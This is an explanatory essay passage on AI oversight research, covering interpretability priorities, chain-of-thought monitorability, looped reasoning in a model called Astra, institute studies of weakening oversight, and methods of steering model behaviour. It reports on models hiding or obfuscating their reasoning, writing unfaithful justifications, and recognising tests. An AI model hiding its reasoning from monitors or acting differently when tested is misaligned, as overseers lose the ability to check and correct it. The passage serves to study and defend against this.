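Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, it announced that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

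Lindsey argues that overseers increasingly need tools that inspect a model's activations directly, because the text it writes tells them less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. People investigating incidents also need these tools, because they often have to establish what was going on inside a model when it acted.

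Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues described it as a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to pragmatic work, in which researchers choose a safety problem that matters now and measure whether their methods help solve it. They treated the repaired test of Sonnet 4.5 as one example to follow. The researchers who worked on that test needed only one direction in the activations and did not have to know how the rest of the network worked.

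One argument for continuing the ambitious programme is that partial tools cannot do everything it was meant to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called finding out how models operate "a task of overriding importance". Researchers originally hoped that reading a network as programmers read code would let them predict problems in models that nobody had built yet. Translated activations describe a model's state only on the inputs examined, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that these descriptions give no insight into the algorithms a model implements. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and thought they would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. If Cammarata is right about neurons, the ambitious programme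 may have stalled because of a mistaken belief about networks, and would now be worth restarting.

The two camps differ mainly over how likely a complete account is, and how soon. Both can agree that only a nearly complete account would make finding no misalignment strong evidence of safety. A partial tool that finds nothing may have missed something in the 20–40% of variance it does not explain, been applied to the wrong layer, or failed to translate what was there into words. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as adding that "failure to do so tells us little". He doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks research that helps with earlier systems is still worth investing in.

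On the evidence so far, the pragmatists have the better case for the next few years. Partial tools helped to diagnose two real problems, the faulty training data in Opus 4.6 and the failed test of Sonnet 4.5. Each time, the researchers treated the reading as a lead and confirmed it by other means. That is a sensible rule for any auditor, but confirmation takes too long for an automatic monitor watching a running agent.

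All these methods also depend on the fact that today's models happen to represent many things in ways people can decode. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, lists this among the properties that may be lost as AI develops further. The institute warns that some of these losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties.

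## Can a system be built so that its reasoning stays legible?

Before training starts, developers choose an architecture, and that choice settles much of what overseers will be able to read. It determines what the model can carry over from one token to the next, and so how much of its work has to pass through text. Training then affects how informative that text is.

### When visible text is the only memory

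Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether a language model is observable in the control-theory sense. They treat the model as a window of c tokens, x = (x₁, …, x_c). At each step a function φ, the network itself, turns the window into a list of scores, and a rule π picks the next token from the scores. The window then drops its oldest token and takes in the new one:

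x(t+1) = (x₂(t), …, x_c(t), π(φ(x(t)))).

The theorem holds for any deterministic φ and π. After t steps, an observer who has seen only the output can reconstruct the last t tokens of the window, and once t reaches c, the whole window. This follows because every token that enters the window also appears in the output. If c is 4 and the model has just printed "the cat sat down", those four words are the whole window, whatever it contained at the start.

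Control theorists distinguish between working out a system's current state and recovering its initial state, and only the second counts as observability in the strict sense. The observer of the four-word model knows its current window exactly but may never learn what text it started with. Today's models have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and few conversations produce enough output to fill them. So in practice the observer needs to have seen the starting text, which together with the output determines the window at every step.

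The theorem depends on two design assumptions: the model has no memory except the tokens in its window, and it shows every token it feeds back to itself. Determinism matters less, because an observer can still see which tokens the model picked even if it picked them partly at random.

Reconstructing a model's state is much easier than understanding it. Anyone who has the weights and the full text can rerun the model and recompute its activations, but the result is the same millions of unlabelled numbers that interpretability researchers struggle with. A model that answers a hard sum without showing any working still satisfies the theorem, but the context window contains only the question and the answer, so a reader learns nothing about the method. Most users of commercial models don't have the weights, so they have only the text to go on.

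### What hidden prompts change

Companies that offer chatbots usually put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. If the user can't see these instructions, part of the window never appears in the output and the theorem no longer applies to that user. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They put one of 100 different hidden tokens before an ordinary sentence, had the model continue by always choosing the most likely token, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. As many as 35% of the hidden tokens led to exactly the same text with GPT-2, and as many as 20% did with LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompt was an average of ten random tokens, which corresponds to no word, the figures were 70% for GPT-2 and 15% for LLaMA-2-7B.

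The researchers could tell more of the hidden tokens apart by optimising the user prompt to make them produce different outputs. On GPT-2, this shrank the largest group that remained indistinguishable to 1% of the possibilities. However, the optimised prompt was a list of numbers rather than words, so an ordinary user could not type it.

We can probably infer little about current models from the percentages. One stray token is a weak instruction, so it isn't surprising that a small model often ignores it. But the gap is real, as it was with the two numbers and their sum. It also depends on the observer. The company knows its own system prompt and can reconstruct the state, and it could let users or auditors do the same by publishing the prompt.

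A change of architecture is harder to undo. In a second theorem, Liu and colleagues let the model feed back a list of numbers, Kφ(x) for some matrix K, instead of a token. They prove that for some choices of K and φ, the output is the same whatever state the model starts in, so nobody can work out the state from it. A model with such a loop is therefore not guaranteed to be legible, though the theorem doesn't show that every such model is opaque.

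### Why written reasoning is evidence

Most language models are transformers, in which information moves upward from layer to layer. When the model processes a token, each layer can use the activations of earlier tokens, but only from lower layers. A result from the top of the network can get back to the bottom only as a token. This limits how many steps a model can carry out in sequence without writing anything. Suppose a network has 30 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and the calculation has 200 steps that must be done in order. The model needs at least seven passes, so it must write down at least six intermediate results.

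Hard problems force models to do some of their work in text, but that doesn't explain why people can read the text. The usual explanation is that models first learn to imitate human writing, and later training mostly leaves the words with their ordinary meanings. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that reinforcement learning does not reward a model for making its reasoning look good if the grader scores only the final answer. It also argues that because training reinforces the reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers, the text should contain thinking that was useful for reaching them.

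*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents tests of how well monitoring a model's reasoning works. Some tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the answer. Others check whether the monitor can work out how the model did a task, or whether the model's output has a particular property. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the model's actions. The paper found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

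*Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review on a forum for AI safety researchers, notes that GPT-5 sometimes produced gibberish in its reasoning and that models often leave out important steps. Reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning it misrepresents how the model got its answer. A model may settle on an answer in its activations and then write a justification for it, much as Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out its sum before it called the tool. The architecture allows this whenever a problem is short enough to solve in one pass.

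Reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that training on problems whose answers a program can check can improve monitorability even when that is not a goal of the training. The improvement seems to come largely from the model settling into narrower, more predictable patterns. But very hard training problems brought almost no improvement, and allowing longer texts during training sometimes reduced monitorability even while performance rose. Monitorability was also consistently lower on harder test problems, where an overseer most needs to follow the reasoning. A model that needs to write down intermediate results will produce some text, but that text may not be clear. Models may also learn to hide reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone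 can make written reasoning less informative, though two changes to the training reduced the problem.

### Latent reasoning and looped networks

A developer can let a model reason for longer without producing text. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its top-layer activations directly back into the bottom layer, as in the second theorem, many times before it produces a token. A looped network is a milder version that runs the same layers several times for each token, then outputs the token as usual.

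Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has proposed a way to measure how much these designs add. Building on work at Google DeepMind, it writes the network as a circuit of simple operations, each combining two numbers, and finds the longest chain of operations that does not pass through readable text. For a standard transformer, the length of this chain is roughly

layers × (4 log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17),

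where width is the number of activations each layer passes on per token and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width adds only 240. Running all the layers twice for each token doubles the figure to 9,840, the same as for an ordinary network with 120 layers. A thousand steps of latent reasoning multiply it by a thousand, to 4.9 million.

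No openly published model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, according to Redwood Research, and the depth of such models has not grown much in recent years. Companies have extended models' reasoning by having them write more. A large latent-reasoning model would therefore depart sharply from current practice, but a network looped twice might be no deeper than existing models.

This distinction became important in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's "across most output token lengths", according to OpenAI documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring could become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes",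 according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). He also wrote that the depth of the company's current models "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", in a statement quoted in *What Is a Looped Transformer?*.

If so, Astra is a long way from unlimited latent reasoning. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that looping does not suppress written reasoning. He says it probably reduces the number of steps a model writes out for the same problem, but that training a larger model does this too. The forum analysis *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* agrees that the depth of such a network is bounded, but still regards the architecture as a step towards opaque reasoning.

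Astra can nevertheless solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute tested models on mathematics problems with no working allowed. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A forum post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, describes a smaller test in which a model has to follow a list of sums, each using earlier results, and give the final value immediately. Astra could follow about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol before its success rate fell to half, and about seven times as many as GPT-4.

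According to the post, the second number is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's factor of two, and the loops probably allow longer hidden chains than his statement implies. A less alarming possibility is better training. Depth is an upper limit on the number of dependent steps, and a better-trained network can use more of its depth or find shortcuts that need fewer steps. Redwood Research says that the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, and that the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture playing a significant part. The trend is unwelcome under either explanation, because even if general improvement is responsible, a company could avoid every suspicious architecture and its models could still write down less of their reasoning than they do now.

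A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is encouraging, but if the flagging system relies partly on written reasoning, less informative reasoning would also lower the count.

### The experts' forecast

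Researchers had expected much of this. More than 40 of them, from rival companies, had signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Quartz summarised as a warning that readable reasoning could soon disappear. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a broader study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. Its 25 experts came from AI companies, government, charities and universities.

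The institute distinguishes four "oversight surfaces", places where an overseer can look: a model's activations, its written reasoning, its actions in the outside world, and the messages that agents send one another. It identifies more than twenty ways that oversight of these surfaces could degrade. Some are architectural changes, such as latent reasoning or memories stored as lists of numbers instead of notes. Others are side effects of progress, such as models' growing ability to recognise tests. The institute rates each by severity and likelihood, where "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI research is fully automated.

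The experts disagreed on several questions:

- Will latent reasoning replace reasoning in text? If it does, overseers lose one of their strongest sources of evidence.
- Can developers prevent harm by watching and blocking actions alone? If they can, legible reasoning matters less. If not, they need better evidence before release that a model is aligned.
- Do staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave reveal anything about its conduct elsewhere?
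- Does a model trained to be honest about its reasoning stay honest in real use, or only in situations like those in training?

According to the study, monitoring actions provides a minimum of oversight but is not enough by itself. It works best when the harm is obvious. Deleting a company's backups is easy to spot, but a subtly biased choice of data for an experiment might look like any other choice unless the overseer can see the reason for it.

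Taylor, the lead author, personally rates current oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and thinks overseers can usually catch deliberate bad behaviour. He worries that researchers may be working under unusually easy conditions. The institute's December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties it tracks are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

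### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers could train models to keep their written reasoning informative. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its answer. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

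During training, the model attempts each problem 16 times. For an answer o that followed reasoning z, the researchers compare the probability the model gives to o after z with the average probability it gives to o after each of the 16 reasoning texts:

Î = log p(o | z) − log [average of p(o | z_k)].

In a group of four instead of 16, if an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three texts, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four texts, the reasoning made no difference and the reward is zero. Nobody has to label any reasoning as good or bad to calculate this. The researchers adjust for the length of the answer and cap the reward so that it doesn't outweigh the reward for doing the task.

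Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can help a monitor only if it carries some information about the output, but that this isn't enough. An overseer usually cares about one property of the output, such as whether a program does what the user asked. Reasoning that discusses only what to call the variables helps predict the program's text but not whether the program works. The paper shows that reading the reasoning can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information the reasoning gives about the relevant property beyond what the prompt gives. The training reward increases information about the whole output, in the hope that information about that property will also increase.

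Companies train models to reason briefly because every token costs money. In the clearest experiment, researchers trained gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, this way and tested it on 198 difficult science questions. Another model scored its reasoning from 0 to 1 for coverage, meaning whether it contained what a reader would need to reproduce the answer. The researchers then trained gpt-oss-120B further with the new reward and a penalty for drifting from its previous answers.

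| Version of the model | Accuracy | Coverage | Median reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.89 | 886 |
| Shortened | 0.46 | 0.74 | 256 |
| Shortened, then new reward with a strong penalty | 0.47 | 0.81 | 341 |
| Shortened, then new reward with a weak penalty | 0.46 | 0.86 | 598 |
| Original, then new reward | 0.50 | 0.92 | 950 |

Shortening the reasoning did not reduce accuracy or make the sentences harder to follow, but it left out steps. The new reward restored most of them. It did more than make the model wordier, since with the weak penalty the model recovered most of its coverage using about two-thirds of the original tokens. But every model trained with the reward wrote more than without it, which would noticeably raise costs for a company that pays for billions of answers.

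In other experiments with much smaller models on programming and mathematics, written reasoning became less informative during ordinary training, and the new reward largely prevented this. The reward also repaired a model whose reasoning had become misleading, raising a monitor's accuracy from 72.8% to 100%. The results were weaker for translating mathematical statements into a formal language.

An experiment that trained Qwen3-32B to mention more often that it had recognised a test should make developers cautious. With stronger penalties, the share of reasoning texts that mentioned this rose from 11.8% to as much as 28.1%, but with a weak penalty it fell to 7.2%. The researchers couldn't establish whether the trained model recognised tests more often or was only more likely to mention it when it did. They also acknowledge that the reward is hard to optimise stably. Because the model being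 trained supplies the probabilities used to calculate the reward, the reward could favour text that is informative to the model but not to a human reader. Using a different model to compute the probabilities might help.

*Loss of Oversight* recommends nearly the opposite, that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training so that they remain an independent check. A teacher who marks pupils on their rough notes will get tidier notes, but will trust them less as a record of how the pupils think. Anwar and colleagues reply that leaving the reasoning alone hasn't protected it, because shortening and other routine stages of training erode it anyway. Their reward also puts less pressure on the reasoning than most, because it favours no particular conclusion. Both positions could be partly right, and a developer might train for informative reasoning while reserving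 another source, such as probes on activations, to check the result.

Less direct methods avoid rewarding the text at all. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing overall. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes teaching a model to stop its pass through the layers early when the next token is easy to predict. Because the model would do less computation internally, it should have to write more of its reasoning down. The proposal is at an early stage and would also trade speed for legibility.

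### Networks designed to be interpretable

Some researchers would rather make the network itself readable than rely on the reasoning it writes out. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit in a layer is connected to every unit in the layer below, so a single behaviour may involve thousands of weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. They then deleted parts of each model until only those needed for a simple task were left.

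One task was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to follow by hand. Two units in an early layer detect the quotation mark and its type, and a later layer locates the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

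The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and the team had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Nobody will build a frontier model this way while it takes that much computing. Sparse models may be more useful for teaching researchers what circuits look like before they search for them in ordinary networks. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary networks already have one main job, there is also less reason to make models sparse.

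Concept-based models instead have to make decisions from concepts that people have chosen. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split an image classifier into two parts. The first predicts the concepts, and the second makes its decision from those predictions alone. To identify a bird, the model first estimates features such as wing colour and beak shape, then names the species. A user who sees that the model has got the wing colour wrong can correct it, which can change the predicted species, so the design offers some control as well as transparency.

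The loss of accuracy was modest. The bottleneck models identified about 76–80% of the birds, depending on how they were trained, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs of arthritis such as bone spurs, they did at least as well as the ordinary network. But somebody had to label the concepts in the training images, and the list of concepts had to include nearly everything relevant to the decision. This is feasible for birds and knees, but no one can write such a list in advance for a general-purpose language model. The exact values of the first part's estimates may also carry extra information, so that a wing-colour estimate of 0.62 conveys more than the colour of the wing.

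Both designs therefore suit narrow systems best. A hospital that wants to grade X-rays can use a legible model with few drawbacks, so it has little justification for using an opaque one.

### Tracking what can be seen

For general-purpose models, the more immediate proposal is to measure and report how legible their reasoning is. The AI Security Institute wants developers to state which properties their safety claims depend on and to forecast whether those properties will last, so that an argument for a model's safety doesn't "silently expire" when a successor model reasons differently. It also asks them to keep logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour.

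Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to regularly publish how deep their models' unwritten computation can go, along with the results of monitorability tests. Outside experts would check both. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade monitorability against performance. The rules would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. Prototypes that never leave the company would be included because a company can abandon an architecture more easily before building products on it.

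Depth suits this purpose because anyone who knows the design can calculate it before training, whereas monitorability tests need a finished model. But it is a crude measure. It doesn't detect whether the text has turned into gibberish, and Redwood Research acknowledges that it overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a current model that performs long chains of trivial operations.

The main objection to these measures is that they would slow progress. Latent reasoning might make models cheaper or more capable, and a company that gave it up could fall behind one that did not. Redwood Research accepts that there are trade-offs with performance and that its scheme would reveal some intellectual property. But reporting alone would hardly delay anyone. A company could publish its model's depth as a multiple of some open model's, and outsiders could confirm the figure by interviewing staff, without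 seeing the architecture. Giving up a better architecture could put a company at a large disadvantage, depending on how much better it is, and at present only the companies that have tried one are in a position to know that.

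## How precisely can behaviour be steered?

An overseer who can follow a model's reasoning still needs a way to change what the model does. A developer can alter the model's weights, its input text, or its activations while it runs. These methods differ in who can use them, how long the change lasts, and how much they change besides the intended behaviour.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or select good answers, and training makes those answers more probable, using the same −log p error as the first stage of training. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes this as drawing out and formatting abilities that the model mostly has already. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation and memory, so many developers use low-rank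 adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA might add the product of a 4,000 × 8 table and an 8 × 4,000 table, so that training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Developers also train models on feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to maximise the average of

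R(x) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)),

where R(x) is the reward model's score for answer x, π(x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, and π_ref(x) is the probability it gave before this stage began. The second term penalises drift. If training has raised an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. This keeps the model from moving too far towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. But as Amo Alonso and Pavone point out, it does not repair a reward model that measures the wrong thing.

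A change to a model's weights lasts and applies to every user, which suits behaviour that should never vary. Its effects are hard to control precisely, though, because developers do not choose how the model generalises from the training examples and scores. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to continue correct text, whereas in use it continues text it has written itself. One early mistake can put the model in a situation that the examples never covered, and further mistakes may follow. Amo Alonso and Pavone add that small later changes to the weights can undo the training, and that no training set can list every user, task and setting in advance.

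### Changing the input

Prompting is the easiest way to control a model and the only one open to ordinary users. A prompt takes effect immediately and lasts as long as it stays in the model's context window. Developers write prompts for particular products, and they also write general rules of conduct and train their models to follow them.

When instructions conflict, the model needs an order of priority. Typically the developer's rules come first, then those of the business that built a product on the model, then the user's requests. A bank might tell its chatbot to discuss only banking. The user can ask for shorter answers but can't lift that restriction, and the bank can't lift the developer's ban on helping with weapons. Instructions in a web page that the model reads should have no authority.

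An operating system enforces such an order of priority in code, by checking a user's permissions before it opens a file. A language model receives the developer's rules, the bank's instructions and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts. It gives some parts more authority than others only because it was trained to, and like any learned behaviour, this can fail.

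Prompts also give users no numerical control over the strength of a request, such as one for a "slightly more formal" answer.

### Changing the activations

Activation steering does provide a dial. While the model runs, a program adds a fixed direction v to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The simplest way to find v is the difference of averages that also serves as a crude probe. If a model's activations average (4, 5) on formal texts and (1, 1) on informal ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). With α = 10, the activations (2, 1) become (8, 9). Researchers find a suitable layer and strength by trial.

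A negative α suppresses a behaviour, as when Anthropic subtracted the direction for test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can also take v from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or learn it by the same kind of training that sets the weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and an operator can switch it off at any time. But it requires access to the activations, which customers of commercial models do not have.

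### What a prompt can reach

A good method of control is no use if the desired output is out of reach. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this for prompts. They treat the text so far as the model's state and the prompt as the control input. For a starting text x₀, the reachable set is

R(x₀) = {y : some prompt u leads the model to produce y from x₀}.

A model is strictly controllable if this set contains every possible text for every starting text. The experiments use a looser condition. Given a collection of starting texts and target outputs, a model is k-ε controllable if prompts of at most k tokens fail to reach the target in no more than a fraction ε of cases.

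Researchers took passages from Wikipedia and used a program to search for prompts that would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. On three models of the time, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, prompts of up to ten tokens could produce the passage's actual next token at least 97% of the time, and any of the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. Sometimes four tokens or fewer were enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

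These results concern single tokens on old models, and the search programs may find strings that no person would think of writing. But they do show that a low initial probability doesn't prove an output is unreachable. That is useful to an operator, but it also means a developer can't rely on low probability to prevent an unwanted output.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, with probability 1, steering produces activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. Because the number of possible prompts is limited, the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered state almost always falls between them. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against treating a successful steering attack as proof that users could achieve the same result with text.

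However, the proof is about exact internal states, and different states can produce the same words. If prompts could produce only whole-number states, adding 0.37 to 3 would give a state that no prompt could produce, but 3.37 might still lead to the same output as 3. Anthropic measured an 8% rate of misbehaviour in the steered Sonnet 4.5. No conversation would therefore exactly reproduce the state that led to this rate, but some might come close enough to have the same effect.

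### Asking for a given formality

People usually care about some property of a reply, such as its length or tone, more than its exact words. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines reachability for such properties over a whole conversation. At each turn, the user supplies an input, the model replies, and a measuring function turns the reply into a value. The reachable set after a given number of turns contains every value that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce from a given opening. A model is controllable on a range of values if every opening can lead to every value in that range.

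Under that definition, a single failed opening makes a model uncontrollable, so the researchers allow a fixed share of openings to fail. Suppose there are four possible openings, and the user may request sentences of one to ten words. If three of the openings can lead to a five-word sentence, that length counts as controllable with an allowance of 25%. For continuous properties, they also accept values within a set distance of the target.

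In the main experiment, an automated user asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each story's formality. If the score was off, the user replied that the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. Each conversation lasted five turns. The allowance for failed openings was 10%.

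Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable after five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. Gemma3-4B's controllable range covered barely half the scale, according to Amo Alonso and Pavone. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. This benefit makes sense because the scoring network defines the scale, and even a human writer would want to see some scored stories before writing one with a formality of 0.3.

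Even when a model is fully controllable, meaning that some request leads to each level of formality, a request for 0.3 may not produce 0.3. Qwen3-4B was the most accurate of the three models when given examples, with a median error of 0.09. The models also overshot, often following a story that was too formal with one that was too informal, although the feedback contained everything needed to close in on the target.

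The team also tested Qwen models of different sizes without examples. The controllable range kept growing up to the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, but accuracy mostly stopped improving at around 4 billion. The largest model's average error was still about 0.25, while stories of random formality would give 0.33. The paper gives the test's length as five turns in one place and one turn in another, so it is unclear whether the models could have used feedback to improve.

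The leading models of 2026 are much larger and may do better. Results also varied greatly by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a given length. The best image generator was off by about 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20, and no image generator could reliably put an object in a given part of the picture.

Cheng and colleagues give a statistical guarantee for these results. After sampling enough conversations, they can be 95% confident that they have seen every level of formality that such conversations produce with more than some small probability. The proof requires no knowledge of how the model works and assumes only that the measured property has an upper and a lower limit.

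The guarantee holds only for the specific combination of inputs, openings and measuring function tested. A model that passes with polite English requests has no guarantee for rude or Korean ones. Likewise, "unreachable" means unreachable with the kind of request sampled. The researchers had checked by hand that some input could produce even the extremes of the formality scale.

### Prompting against steering

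*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared control through the weights, the input and the activations on the same task. Two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, had to answer ordinary instructions while including one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which gives the most weight to the lowest grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0, as when a fluent essay about the bridge ignores the instruction.

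*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and measured many more side effects. The table combines results from both studies, all on scales of 0 to 2. The last two columns show how much more strongly the concept appeared, and how much less relevant the answers were, than without steering.

| Method | What it changes | Overall score (2025) | Gain in concept (2026) | Loss of relevance (2026) |
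|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | 0.68 | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| Learned direction | Activations | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The 2025 scores are averages over both models, and the 2026 figures are for the smaller model with English instructions. Full fine-tuning is an exception because both teams tested it on at most 20 concepts, and Wu and colleagues tested it only on the smaller model.

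Prompting had the best overall score in 2025, and its lead over the other methods was much larger on the bigger model. A direction can detect a concept accurately and still steer the model poorly. The difference of averages, for example, was among the best methods for detection, scoring 0.94 where guessing gives 0.5, but it did badly at steering.

One reason may be that a prompt can influence each new token as much or as little as needed, while ordinary steering pushes every token equally hard. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes how a prompt's effects spread through the layers and reach later tokens through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. To vary the push from token to token, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate what prompts do to the activations. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one version of this method expressed concepts more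 strongly than prompting did, but with more side effects. On either model, any activation method that beat prompting at expressing the concept also did more harm elsewhere.

Sparse autoencoders have partly recovered from their poor result in 2025, when they scored 0.17. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the tags on Stack Exchange posts to label the features and chose a separate strength for each one. The autoencoders then performed nearly as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for judging steering as a technique, but an operator who wants results can take advantage of that training.

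*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with prompting on goals at three levels of detail. For example, a model might have to express autonomy in general, express it through choices a person makes for themselves, or include the exact word "self-authored". On personality goals like these, Gemma-2-9B steered with a difference-of-averages direction scored 3.10 out of 4 at each of the first two levels, about the same as with a prompt. For exact words it scored 0.05, against 3.17 with a prompt. A direction learned through training did better, at 2.12. Steering can therefore shift a model's general manner about as well as a prompt can, but it is poor at specifying details.

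### What else changes

In almost every study, stronger steering did more damage. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviours in three open models. They steered each behaviour they could, at several strengths, and had another model score the replies on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs were linked, so steering one typically shifted 22 to 33 others. The median shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

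Much of this followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. Pushing a model to take more initiative, for example, also tended to make its explanations longer. Other effects were harder to predict. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Engineers often use the similarity between two steering directions to predict whether one will disturb the other. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict opposite effects like these, and it explained at most 23% of the variation.

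Ong and colleagues had more success by using unsteered runs to estimate how a push travels through the later layers. For the major side effects, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases. These predictions could help an engineer decide what to test first, but at least one in five was wrong, so the tests are still necessary.

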